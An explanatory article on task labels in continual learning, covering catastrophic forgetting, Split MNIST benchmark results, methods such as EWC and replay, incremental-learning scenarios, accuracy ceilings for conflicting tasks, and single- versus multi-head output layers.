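# Task labels in continual learning: when a learner must know the current task, and what that costs

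## What continual learning is and what a task label tells the learner

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that trains one model on data arriving in stages, where later data differ from earlier data and the model has to keep what it learned before. It is also called incremental or lifelong learning. In ordinary training, the whole dataset is available from the start and is shuffled, so the model sees all kinds of data throughout training. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as incremental learning from a non-stationary data stream. Non-stationary means that the data's distribution changes over time, and incremental means that new knowledge adds to the old instead of overwriting it.

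Neural networks are bad at continual learning. When one trains on a new task, its skill at the old one drops fast, sometimes to nothing. This happens because the network stores everything in one shared set of weights, and training on task B moves the weights that task A depended on. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the damage might be mild, because many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that they don't, as did Roger Ratcliff in 1990. McCloskey and Cohen found the loss so much worse than human forgetting that they described it as catastrophic, and the name catastrophic forgetting stuck. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists learning without forgetting among the field's major unresolved challenges.

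The obvious remedy is to keep all the old data and retrain from scratch on everything, which companies often do at regular intervals. This works, but it takes more computing and storage at every stage, and sometimes the old data are private and cannot be kept.

### Split MNIST

The effect is easy to see in Split MNIST, a popular toy problem. MNIST contains 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. Split MNIST divides the digits into five pairs, for example 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9, and the network learns the pairs one after another. While it trains on 2 and 3, it no longer gets any zeros or ones.

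van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, ran this with a network of two hidden layers, 400 units each, and gave it 2,000 batches of 128 images from each pair. After the last pair they tested it on all ten digits. It scored 19.89%. That is almost exactly a fifth, which is what a network gets by naming the last pair nearly perfectly and missing everything else. Then they trained the same network for the same number of batches, with all ten digits mixed into every batch, and it scored 98.17%. So the network had plenty of room for ten digits, and the order of the images did the damage.

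We can also score the sequential network by giving it a task label with each test image, a note such as "this one is from the pair 2 and 3". The network then only has to choose between two digits, and its accuracy rises to 84.32%, though it has no extra protection against forgetting. Blind guessing would get 50%. The size of the jump depends on the set-up. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) used a smaller network and a single pass over each pair, and measured 19.60% without the label and 94.94% with it. In both set-ups, the label raises accuracy by more than sixty points, even though it contains no information about handwriting.

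### Tasks, labels and boundaries

A task, or context, is a stretch of data with its own distribution or its own correct answers. Usually both change together, as in Split MNIST, but one can change without the other. In an example from Lesort's doctoral thesis, *Continual Learning* (2020), a classifier learns to separate white cats from white dogs, and later black cats from black dogs. The images have changed and the network may well forget the white ones, but the classes are still cat and dog, so Lesort counts this as one task. If cars and bikes come next, the classes change too, and so does the task. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias call the stretch of data a "context" because they found the word "task" too overloaded.

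Researchers define tasks for convenience, usually by dividing the data stream into parts within which the distribution stays constant (Douillard and Lesort, 2021, *Continuum*). *Continuum* describes a software library for building such streams. In the library's version of Split MNIST, each training example consists of an image, its digit, and a task number. The task number is the task label, and Douillard and Lesort distinguish two uses of it.

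A training-time task label accompanies the training data. It helps the algorithm detect that the data distribution has changed and avoid interference, in which learning a new task worsens performance on earlier ones. When the label changes from 1 to 2, for example, the algorithm can save a copy of the network or identify which weights were important for the first task.

A test-time task label accompanies an input to the trained model and identifies the task that the input came from. Douillard and Lesort describe it as a supervision signal for inference. Supervision normally ends with training, but here someone or something keeps supplying part of the answer for as long as the system is in use. In Split MNIST, for example, the label "2 and 3" rules out eight of the ten possible answers before the network processes the image.

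Douillard and Lesort argue that a learner needs the task label only when the input alone doesn't determine which problem to solve. Their example is a robot that has learned to walk and to jump. When it is standing still, its sensors report the same thing for both tasks, and walking and jumping are both correct. In Lesort's notation, the right output is a function $h^*(x, t)$ of the input $x$ and the label $t$, and $t$ can't be recovered from $x$. In Split MNIST, however, a picture of a 3 contains the information that it is a 3, so the label makes the problem easier but a good enough network could do without it.

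Labels of either sort take effort to provide, and a stream may have few of them. Lesort distinguishes streams in which every change of distribution is labeled, streams in which only some are, and streams in which none are.

A boundary signal is weaker than a training-time label because it marks that the task has changed but not what it has changed to. This hardly matters in the standard set-up because, as Buzzega and colleagues note, an algorithm that gets boundary signals can number the tasks itself with a counter. But that only works if the tasks come one after another and never return. If the digits 0 and 1 come back after 4 and 5, the counter moves on to task 4 instead of going back to task 1, and the algorithm treats old material as new.

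### How the methods work, and where the label comes in

Most methods for reducing forgetting belong to one of four families (surveys cut the field more finely, and many real systems mix them).

The first family puts a penalty on changing important weights. The best-known member is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After task A the algorithm estimates how much each weight matters to A. While it learns task B it minimises

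$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_k F_k \,(w_k - a_k)^2$$

Here $w$ is the vector of all the weights, $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, $a_k$ is the value of weight $k$ at the end of task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. $F_k$ is the importance of weight $k$, taken from the Fisher information. Near a minimum this equals the curvature of the loss, so a large $F_k$ means that even a small change in that weight hurts task A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. The method depends on this variation in stiffness. When they gave every weight the same spring, the network kept tolerable performance on A but could not learn B properly.

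EWC makes a network somewhat less able to learn new tasks. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication that reuses the original's title, found that networks forgot much less with EWC than with plain training on two MNIST variants, one with scrambled pixels and one with rotated images, but learned new tasks slightly less efficiently. Researchers call this trade-off the stability-plasticity dilemma. EWC also requires a signal when a task ends, because that is when it computes $F$ and fixes the anchor values.

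Distillation, the second family, preserves the network's behaviour while letting its weights change. One version, learning without forgetting, keeps a copy of the network from before the new task and runs the new images through it. The current network then learns the new classes while also being trained to give outputs similar to the copy's on those images. In Split MNIST, for example, a network trained only on 0 and 1 processes an image of a 2, and its output becomes a training target for the current network. Van de Ven and colleagues note in their 2024 chapter that this tends to work well when the inputs of different tasks have similar structure, but nothing guarantees that they will. This algorithm also needs a task boundary, to determine when to make the copy.

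Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. The system keeps a small buffer of past images, or trains a second network to generate imitations of them, and adds the loss on these to the loss on the current task. The system can fill the buffer without task information by using reservoir sampling, which gives every example in the stream the same chance of being in the buffer, even if the stream's length is unknown in advance.

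The last family of methods reserves part of the network for each task. That part may be an output layer, a mask that switches on a subset of units, or even a complete network. Separate networks prevent forgetting because later training never overwrites them, but what is learned on one task can't improve performance on another. These methods need a task label at test time to select the right part for each input, unless the system can infer the task itself.

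The 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues includes all four on Split MNIST. Every algorithm received task labels during training. The columns differ in whether the algorithm also received them at test time, with the output layer arranged to match.

| Method | Pair known at test | Any of the ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, one pair after another | 84.32% | 19.89% |
| EWC | 99.06% | 20.64% |
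| Learning without forgetting | 99.60% | 21.89% |
| Replay, 100 stored images per digit | 98.98% | 88.79% |
| A small separate network per pair | 99.57% | cannot run |
| All ten digits together | 99.67% | 98.17% |

With the task label, the four families score within a point of one another. Without it, EWC and learning without forgetting barely improve on doing nothing, while replay loses about ten points but is the only one of the four that still works. A reader who saw only the results with the label could therefore conclude that forgetting is solved. Even the simple approach of using small separate networks, with the same total number of parameters as the single network, beats EWC.

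### A label in training, at test, at both or at neither

Labels can be present or absent at each stage, which makes four cases.

In task-incremental learning, the learner knows which task it is doing during both training and testing. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of someone who learns the piano and then the violin, and who knows which instrument is involved at each lesson and at the concert. The label need not be an explicit tag, as long as the situation makes the task clear.

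More often, task labels are available only during training. A photo program might learn cats and dogs one month and cows and horses the next. Its developers know which batch is which, but a user's photo comes without a task label and could show any of the four animals. Medical diagnosis can have the same problem. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) rules out task-incremental learning for a diagnostic problem because nobody knows at test time which disease the model should be predicting. Lesort calls labels of this kind "learning labels", in contrast to the musician's "permanent labels", and treats needing a label as a form of needing supervision. In Lesort's view, that need is legitimate during training, when labels help a great deal, but is a shortcoming afterwards because it limits what the system can do on its own.

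A driver gets no task labels, either while learning or after getting a licence. Rain gets heavier and turns to sleet with no sign marking where one condition ends and the next begins. The driver can manage without labels because the right actions come from the same small set in any weather.

If Split MNIST images come with their digit labels, the first image labelled "2" reveals that the task has changed, even if the experimenter withholds the task label. Douillard and Lesort call the task label implicit in such cases. *Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) goes further and treats them as if task labels had been given during training. To withhold the task label fully, the experimenter has to use the same set of answers in every task, for instance by asking only whether the digit is odd or even. It is worth checking for this whenever a paper calls its method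 "task agnostic", which, according to the 2024 chapter, can mean no task label at test, no task label in training, no notice of task switches, or no distinct tasks at all.

The remaining case is a label at test but none in training, and papers differ slightly on how to treat it. Wortsman and colleagues leave it out of their scheme because a test label doesn't help a model that never had one in training. They are surely right when the label is a bare index, since "task 3" means nothing to a network trained without the numbering. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), defines task-free learning in its prose as having no task identities in training or testing, but its formal comparison of the settings marks them as optionally available in testing.

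A learner can have task labels in use even if it had none in training. For example, a program might learn to read scanned paperwork from letters and digits that arrive unsorted. When it later reads a form, the layout shows that a certain box holds a digit, so the program can ignore the letters and read an ambiguous stroke as a 1 rather than an l. Buzzega and colleagues measured the same effect on Split MNIST, using plain replay from a reservoir buffer of 200 images, with no task labels or boundary signals in training. Accuracy was 80.43% when the model had to choose among all ten digits and 97.86% when a task label at test time narrowed the choice to two.

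The task label helps here because it comes with a list of the allowed answers. In Split MNIST, that list follows from the digit names, so Wortsman and colleagues could reply that the training data contained the task labels. That reply is harder to make for the form reader, because the knowledge that the box was for a digit came from the person who designed the form, not from the training data.

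## Deciding whether the learner must be told the task at test time

A learner needs a task label at test time when the same input can have different correct answers in different tasks and users still want all of those answers. If either condition fails, the learner can in principle answer from the input alone, though it may have to infer the task, which can be hard.

Researchers usually sort continual learning problems by what the learner receives and what it has to return, a scheme that comes from van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias. It is a good place to start, but it doesn't settle whether the learner needs a task label.

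### Three mappings

Van de Ven and colleagues split each example into an input $x$, a context label $c$ and a within-context label $y$. For a picture of a 3 in Split MNIST, $x$ is the picture, $c$ stands for the pair 2 and 3, and $y$ stands for "second digit of the pair". The sets of possible inputs, contexts and within-context labels are $\mathcal{X}$, $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$, and the scenarios differ in the function the learner has to learn.

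| Scenario | Mapping | Question in Split MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | $\mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{Y}$ | Given the pair, is this its first or second digit? |
| Domain-incremental | $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ | Is this the first or second digit of its pair, whichever pair that is? |
| Class-incremental | $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{Y}$ | Which of the ten digits is this? |

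In the task-incremental version, the network receives the digit's pair as input. Returning "second of the pair" is then equivalent to returning "3", since the pair and the position together give the digit. In the class-incremental version, the network must predict the pair as well as the position, because naming the digit identifies both.

In the domain-incremental version, the network is not told which pair a digit belongs to and does not have to work it out. If the pairs run in numerical order, the first digits are even and the second digits odd, so the network only has to tell even from odd. Van de Ven and colleagues shuffled the digits among the pairs in every run, which made the two groups arbitrary. They concede that splits of this kind are often unrealistic as domain-incremental problems.

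Permuted MNIST suits that scenario better. Every task contains all ten digits, but each scrambles the pixels in a different fixed pattern. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) describe three versions: name the digit when the pattern is known, name the digit when the pattern is unknown, or name both the digit and the pattern. Wortsman and colleagues point out that with five patterns, a network that names only the digit chooses among 10 answers, while one that must also name the pattern chooses among 50.

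Van de Ven and Tolias hold that any sequence of clearly separated tasks can be used in all three scenarios. A developer can choose a scenario by asking whether the finished system will know the task of each input and, if it won't, whether its answers have to distinguish between tasks.

But a learner can't always solve a problem that a developer sets up as domain-incremental, because the domain-incremental mapping assumes a single right answer for each input. Van de Ven and colleagues explain that the learner can ignore the task in this scenario because every task has the same possible outputs. That explanation is incomplete, because two tasks can have the same possible outputs but different right answers for the same input.

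### Inputs with more than one right answer

The same input may appear in two tasks and need a different target in each. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, gave this reason for attaching a task descriptor to every example. Douillard and Lesort describe such a case, a standing robot that may have to walk or jump.

Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, state the condition in terms of probability. They assume a hidden context variable determines the current data distribution. In a virtual drift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ doesn't, so new inputs arrive and old inputs keep their answers. In a real concept drift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes while $P(x)$ stays fixed. In their example, a recommendation system's user has moods, so the same film can be a good suggestion one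 evening and a bad one the next.

Split MNIST contains only virtual drift, since adding a new pair of digits never changes the correct class of an old image. Adding new classes can be described as a change in $P(y \mid x)$, but Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, avoid this problem by asking whether every instance seen so far keeps its original classification. This is also the easiest form of the test to carry out. The tester takes inputs from an old task that could also appear in the new one, and asks whoever supplies the answers whether they would now answer differently.

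Two tasks can conflict only if an input from one could also turn up in the other. A digit scrambled with one Permuted MNIST pattern practically never matches a digit scrambled with another, so those tasks don't conflict in practice. Rotated MNIST tasks can conflict. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's version, each task rotates the digits by its own fixed angle between 0 and 180 degrees, and an upside-down 6 looks a lot like a 9. A network that doesn't know the angle will sometimes see an image that could reasonably be labeled as either digit.

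Some conflicts don't call for a task label at test time, because the new answer replaces the old one. If a company decides that newsletters no longer count as spam, its filter has to learn during training to stop flagging them, but at test time only the new answer is right. Cossu and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't preserve both concepts when the new one contradicts the old, and that forgetting may then be desirable.

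Old answers can also become correct again, which Cossu and colleagues call a recurring drift. For example, shoppers may want one thing every December and another every June. A learner without a task label can still adapt if it finds out the true answer soon after each prediction, as researchers in streaming machine learning generally assume. A run of mistakes then indicates that the correct answers have changed. A learner that doesn't get this feedback needs some other sign, and the date would probably be enough for the shopping example.

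A label also has to contain the right information. Lesort and colleagues stress that a task label gives only some information about the hidden context. In the recommendation example, a label that identifies the user doesn't specify their mood, so the conflict remains.

### Two digits in one picture

*Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with two tasks that conflict completely. It uses a version of MultiMNIST, a dataset of pictures that each contain two handwritten digits. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) introduced the dataset to test whether a network could recognise overlapping digits. In the 2021 version, each picture is 64 pixels square, with one digit at the top left and the other at the bottom right. The first task is to name the top-left digit, and the second is to name the bottom-right one.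 Both tasks use the same kind of picture, and nothing in the pictures indicates which digit to name.

Kessler and colleagues trained a small image network, LeNet, on one task and then the other, using two methods against forgetting, EWC and GEM, the latter from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's paper. GEM stores some examples from each old task and checks, before each weight update, whether the update would raise the loss on them. If so, it substitutes the closest update that would not. Kessler and colleagues ran both methods on a single-head network, which has one output layer for both tasks, and on a multi-head network, which has an output layer for each task and uses the label to pick one.

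With a single head, the network lost almost 100% of the first task under either method. With two heads it could learn both tasks.

A single-head network can't be right on both tasks if the same input needs a different answer in each, whether it is trained with EWC or GEM. For example, a picture with a 3 at the top left and a 7 at the bottom right should be labelled 3 in the first task and 7 in the second, but the network gets the same picture both times and so must give the same answer. Under EWC, a strong penalty would keep the 3 and a weak one would let the network learn the 7. GEM's rule, applied strictly to identical pictures, would prevent the network from learning the 7 at all. In practice GEM checks only its stored examples, so the network can probably keep its old answers on those few and change them on all other pictures.

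The two digits in a picture always differ, so a network that has learned the second task perfectly gets every picture in the first task wrong, whereas guessing would get 10% right. The second head adds some weights, but adding weights to a single head wouldn't help, because it would still compute only one answer per picture.

Kessler and colleagues call this problem interference, using the word more narrowly than Douillard and Lesort do. They say it arises when tasks are incompatible for the same model and, unlike forgetting, would persist even if the model trained on both tasks together.

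Their Observation 4.1 makes this precise for problems where the answer is a number. It considers two tasks whose inputs cover the same range of possibilities. In task $k$, the answer to input $x$ follows a normal distribution around $f^k(x)$, and the functions $f^i$ and $f^j$ of the two tasks are different. When the tasks are pooled, the answers to a given $x$ can form two clusters, one around each function. A model with a Gaussian likelihood, which in the simplest case means a model trained on squared error, can only fit one cluster. If the tasks are equally common, it minimises

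$$\left(m(x) - f^i(x)\right)^2 + \left(m(x) - f^j(x)\right)^2$$

and the best prediction is the midpoint, $m(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(f^i(x) + f^j(x)\right)$. The midpoint can be wrong for both tasks.

Kessler and colleagues found a similar compromise in a simulated pendulum. They rewarded an agent for holding the pendulum at +90 degrees in one task and at −90 degrees in the other. An agent that replayed experience from both tasks learned to hold it at 0 degrees, the average of the two targets. The averaging is less direct in this case because the agent learns the value of its actions rather than the angle itself.

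MultiMNIST is a classification problem, so Observation 4.1 doesn't literally cover it. A classifier trained on both tasks together would ideally give the 3 and the 7 a probability of one half each. When it has to pick one, it is right half the time. This lets us calculate how well any learner could do.

### The ceiling on accuracy without a label

Suppose that two tasks are equally common, draw on the same inputs, and have different right answers on a fraction $c$ of them. On the other inputs, one answer is right in both tasks. Where the answers differ, a learner without the label can be right in at most one of the two tasks, which is half the time. The best possible accuracy is therefore

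$$A_{\max} = (1 - c) \cdot 1 + c \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

In Kessler and colleagues' pictures the two digits always belong to different classes, so $c = 1$ and the ceiling is 50%. If each digit were chosen independently and uniformly, the two would match one time in ten, so $c$ would be 0.9 and the ceiling 55%. More data, a bigger network or any method against forgetting can't raise accuracy above the ceiling, even if the method keeps all the old data.

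Tasks are seldom equally common in use. If a proportion $\pi$ of the inputs comes from one task and the rest from the other, the learner does best to answer for the commoner task wherever the two conflict, and the ceiling becomes

$$A_{\max} = 1 - c \cdot \min(\pi,\, 1 - \pi)$$

If 90% of requests are for the top-left digit, a system that always names that digit scores 90% but fails on every request for the other one. Continual learning benchmarks typically weight all tasks equally when averaging accuracy, as van de Ven and colleagues note in their 2024 chapter, and on that measure the same system scores 50%. Judging such a system requires the accuracy for each task.

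The input may also give the task away to some degree. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ comes from the first task, and let $d(x)$ be 1 if the two tasks have different answers for $x$ and 0 if they don't. The learner's best policy is to answer for the likelier task, so

$$A_{\max} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, d(x) \cdot \min\left(p(x),\, 1 - p(x)\right) \right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all inputs. If every picture reveals its task, the minimum is zero everywhere and the ceiling is 100%. If half of the MultiMNIST pictures had a coloured frame that showed which digit to name, only the other half would be a gamble, and the ceiling would be 75%.

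The formula also gives an accuracy ceiling for Rotated MNIST. With two equally common tasks, one with upright digits and one with upside-down digits, about a fifth of the pictures are 6s and 9s. If an upside-down 6 were indistinguishable from a 9, and an upside-down 9 from a 6, the learner would get half of that fifth wrong and the ceiling would be 90%. Real handwritten 6s and 9s differ a little in shape, so the true ceiling is somewhat higher. With more than two tasks, the learner should give the most probable answer. If $K$ equally common tasks each have a different answer for the same input, the ceiling on that input is $1/K$.

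For a learner that does everything else perfectly, a label can add at most the gap between the ceiling and 100%. Real learners can gain much more, as the plain sequential network did on Split MNIST, even though a digit's picture already shows which pair it belongs to. Joint training gives a better idea of how much information the label adds there. When the network trained on all ten digits together, the label added only about a point and a half, presumably on badly written digits. The rest of the sequential network's gain made up for accuracy it had lost through sequential training.

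### Being told and working it out

Douillard and Lesort argue that a task label at test time is strictly necessary only when the learner needs context to know which task to solve. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that class-incremental learning requires task identification. These views seem to conflict on Split MNIST with ten possible answers, where each picture has only one right answer but the learner must still identify which pair of digits it belongs to.

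Both views are correct. Douillard and Lesort mean information about the task that someone supplies from outside, whereas in class-incremental learning the learner has to extract it from the input. A network that correctly identifies a 3 has also placed it in the pair 2 and 3, without needing a separate step. Van de Ven and colleagues observe that most networks choose directly from the full list of classes.

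| Problem | Can one input have several right answers? | What the learner needs at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, name the digit | No | To infer the pair from the picture |
| Split MNIST, even or odd | No | Only the picture |
| Permuted MNIST, name the digit | No | Only the picture |
| Rotated MNIST, up to 180 degrees | Yes, for many 6s and 9s | The angle, or tolerance for some errors |
| MultiMNIST, name one of the digits | Yes, always | A label |
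| Robot that walks or jumps, standing still | Yes | A label |
| Spam filter after a change of rules | Yes, but only the newest counts | Only the message |

Inferring the task can be very hard even when the input determines it, because the learner never sees classes from different tasks together. It may have learned to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, without ever needing to learn what separates a 1 from a 2. The training method has to solve this problem. Supplying a label at test time would hide it, but users of a digit reader wouldn't want to enter which pair each digit belongs to.

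The 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues counts a problem as task-incremental whenever the learner is always aware of the task, whether because someone provides the label, the situation makes it clear, or the inputs of the tasks are easy to tell apart. In the last case, the learner has to work out the task from the input, which is easy if, for example, one task uses handwritten digits and another uses photographs of animals. A developer who relies on this should measure how often the learner gets the task wrong, as in any class-incremental problem.

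When two tasks require different answers to the same input, the learner can't infer the task from that input alone, but it may be able to use other information. A robot may be able to tell from its last few seconds of movement that it is halfway through a jump. An agent can also try something and see what reward it gets, which is how Kessler and colleagues' agent, OWL, chooses among its heads. A system that makes a single prediction and never learns the outcome has neither option.

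### When more than one thing changes

In real problems, several things can change at once. Van de Ven and colleagues (2022) allow for this by giving the context several dimensions, each of which can follow a different scenario. The test for conflicting answers then applies to each dimension separately.

*Versatile Incremental Learning* (Park, Lee and Park, 2024) studies a mixture of this kind. The next task may bring new classes, a new domain (the same classes in a different style or setting) or both, and the learner doesn't know in advance which. One of the paper's benchmarks, iDigits, has ten digits in four domains, divided into 20 tasks of two digits each. The learner must tell the digits apart but can ignore the domain, because the right answer for a 3 is the same in all four. No input has two right answers, so the learner doesn't need a task label.

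The mixture is still difficult to learn. EWC scored 68.62% on iDigits when only the domain changed and 21.86% in the versatile setting. L2P, a newer method that uses learned prompts, dropped from 73.83% to 59.07%. Some of the drop must come from the longer sequence, since the versatile setting had 20 tasks and the domain-only version had four. Park and colleagues also identify two kinds of confusion. The network may fail to recognise a familiar class in a new domain, and training on the new version can overwrite the old one. It may also mix up different classes that it learned in different domains.

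Part of their remedy is an output layer that grows. When a known class is hard in a new domain, the network adds a second output unit for it, so it may end up with two units for "3". At test time it uses whichever responds more strongly. Both units stand for the same answer, so the network can specialise by domain without a domain label.

Adding one more kind of variation can change whether a learner needs a task label. Park and colleagues motivate their setting with self-driving cars, which face changes in weather and region. A car doesn't need to be told the weather as long as the road looks different in rain and the right response follows from what the car sees. But if it has to drive in both France and Britain, an empty straight road may look much the same in either country while the correct side to drive on differs. The car then needs to know the country, which satellite positioning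 can supply.

### Instructions as task labels

A language model often has to give different answers for the same input. One user might want a paragraph translated, another might want it summarized, and a third might want a list of its spelling mistakes. The paragraph alone doesn't determine the right answer, so the model needs a task label, which the user's instruction provides.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato allowed for this in 2017. A task descriptor can be a bare integer, they wrote, but it can also be a paragraph of natural language that explains how to solve the task. They expected descriptions of this richer kind to help a learner with tasks for which it had no examples, since it could work out from the wording how the new task relates to the old ones. The number 7 has no such content. (They used integers in their own experiments and left the richer descriptors to later research.)

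An instruction can act as a task label even though it arrives in the same stream of text as the paragraph. Counting it as part of the input $x$ lets us say that the model works without task labels, but the model still needs the same information. An instruction acts as a label if removing it leaves text without one right answer. The question "What is the capital of France?" specifies its own task, but a product review doesn't, because the model might have to rate its sentiment or name the product.

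The same check is useful for experiments in which a language model learns one dataset after another. If each dataset has its own fixed opening instruction, such as "Classify the sentiment of this review", the instruction identifies the task at test time, even though the network has a single output layer. Such results belong with the task-incremental ones.

Users sometimes leave out the instruction. Someone who pastes in an email in a foreign language most likely wants a translation, so the model can follow the policy of answering for the likelier task. It will sometimes be wrong, as the ceiling implies, unless it asks the user what they want.

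## Choosing between one output layer and one per task

Once a developer knows whether each test input will come with a task label, they can choose between one output layer for all tasks (single-head) and one per task (multi-head). The two designs differ mainly in which scores the network has to compare during training and at test time, and this difference explains most of the results in this area.

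### From scores to probabilities

The layers before the last one turn an image into a list of numbers, its features $h$. The last layer has one unit per class. Unit $o$ has its own weights $w_o$ and gives the image a score $z_o = w_o \cdot h$, which researchers call a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_o = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{z_j}} \ \text{ if } o \in A, \qquad p_o = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

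Van de Ven and colleagues get both designs from this formula by changing $A$, the set of active units. In their task-incremental version of Split MNIST, $A$ holds only the two digits of the current pair, so a layer of ten units works as five heads. In the class-incremental version, $A$ holds all ten digits from the start. (They also tried an expanding head, which activates a unit only once its class has appeared, and found little difference.) The domain-incremental version has two units, which all five pairs share.

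The training loss for an image of class $c$ is $-\log p_c$, and its gradient with respect to each active score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Inactive units get no gradient.

Suppose a network with a single head of four active units has learned 0 and 1 and is now training on 2 and 3. For simplicity, let all four scores be zero, so each digit has a probability of 0.25. For an image of a 2, the gradient is −0.75 for unit 2 and +0.25 for the other three. Training moves against the gradient, which raises the score for 2 and lowers the scores for 0, 1 and 3. An image of a 3 then raises the score for 3 and lowers the rest. The scores for 0 and 1 fall every time because training no longer includes images of those digits. Old digits share many strokes with new ones, so these scores fall on old images too, and the network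 ends up classifying every image as a 2 or a 3.

With a separate head for each pair of digits, the image of a 2 activates only units 2 and 3. Their gradients are −0.5 and +0.5, and the weights of units 0 and 1 don't change. This protects the old task only partly, because both heads use the same earlier layers. When those layers change, an old image produces different features, so its head scores it differently.

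### Two heads on unrelated scales

Training heads this way never compares one head's scores with another's. The scores below are invented for a network that learned classes 0 and 1 with one head and then classes 2 and 3 with another.

| Image | Unit 0 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Best in the right head | Best of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2 |
| A 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1 | 3 |
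| A 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 2 | 2 |
| A 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3 | 3 |

The network classifies all four images correctly with the task label, but without it assigns every image to the second head and so misclassifies both old digits. For the image of a 0, the softmax gives 0 a probability of 95% when it runs over only the first head, but 9% when it runs over all four units, where 2 gets 66%.

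Subtracting 5 from every score in the second head makes all four images come out right, with or without the label. The probabilities inside that head don't change, because subtracting 5 from both scores multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by the same factor. The training loss on each task is therefore the same, so training one head at a time doesn't favor the corrected version. The offset between the heads depends on incidental factors such as the starting weights and the length of training. Finding the right correction would mean checking how the second head scores a 0 or a 1, which never happens in training.

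The set of active units can also differ between training and test, which gives four combinations.

| Active in training | Active at test | When the network uses a task label |
|---|---|---|
| Current task's units | That task's units | Training and test |
| All units | All units | Never |
| All units | That task's units | Test only |
| Current task's units | All units | Training only, and it has to compare scores from unrelated heads |

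### What a weight penalty cannot do

A natural response is to protect the old weights better. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, proved that this isn't enough when the network must choose among the classes of all tasks. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of image $x$. For every image $x$ of an old class $i$, and every new class $j$, a correct network needs

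$$\phi(x) \cdot w_i > \phi(x) \cdot w_j$$

Training can never enforce the inequality, because $w_j$ doesn't exist while the network trains on the first task, and no image $x$ from that task is available while it trains on the second. A penalty on weight changes, such as EWC's, can preserve the comparisons within the first task, but the comparisons between tasks are correct only by chance.

Lesort and colleagues illustrate this with two-number features and weights that never change, the strongest possible protection. In the first task, the point (−1, 1) belongs to class 0 and (1, 1) to class 1. The weights $w_0 = (-1, 0)$ and $w_1 = (1, 0)$ separate them. In the second task, (0, −2) belongs to class 2 and (−3, −2) to class 3, and the weights $w_2 = (1, 2)$ and $w_3 = (-1, 3)$ separate those. But (−1, 1) scores 4 for class 3 and only 1 for its own class. Lesort and colleagues mention only this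 error, but the other three points are also misclassified when the scores for all four classes are compared. Adding a constant to the second task's scores can't fix this network, because classifying the first task's points correctly would require lowering those scores by more than 3, while classifying the second task's points correctly would require raising them by more than 6.

The four classes are still separable, since setting each class's weights to its own point, scaled to length one, classifies all four points correctly. This solution uses only one class's data at a time, but it relies on fixed features, and a network normally learns its features during training.

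Lesort and colleagues argue that the features fail for the same reason as the output weights. If the first task is to tell white cats from black cats and the second is to tell white dogs from black dogs, colour is enough for both. The network has no reason to learn what distinguishes a white cat from a white dog, so protecting its weights doesn't help it tell them apart. They trained on three sets of images in turn (handwritten digits, items of clothing and Japanese characters), with ten classes each. Weight protection clearly beat plain training when each set had its own head, but did hardly better with one head for all 30 classes. Replaying 100 stored images per class worked well in both cases. They had tuned the penalties for the multi-head version and reused the settings, which put the single-head version at some disadvantage. That probably doesn't explain the failure, because van de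 Ven and Tolias searched for the best setting in each scenario and EWC still scored 20.01% on Split MNIST without task labels.

The proof does not rule out partial success. Van de Ven and Tolias tested a version of Permuted MNIST in which the network must identify both the digit and the scrambling pattern. A variant of EWC reached 33.88% accuracy, compared with 17.26% for plain training and 97.59% for joint training.

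EWC also has a flaw that follows from the gradient $p_k - y_k$. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, point out that EWC computes the importance of a weight from the square of this gradient after training, when the network is usually confident and right. At a probability of 0.9 for the correct class the squared term is 0.01, and at 0.999 it is 0.000001, so the weights behind the most confident correct answers are rated least important. Their fix reverses the sign of all the scores while computing importance, which makes the term large for those answers. They found that this considerably outperforms ordinary EWC in class-incremental learning without stored images. The fix protects the right weights better, but it doesn't give the network any more chance to compare old images with new classes.

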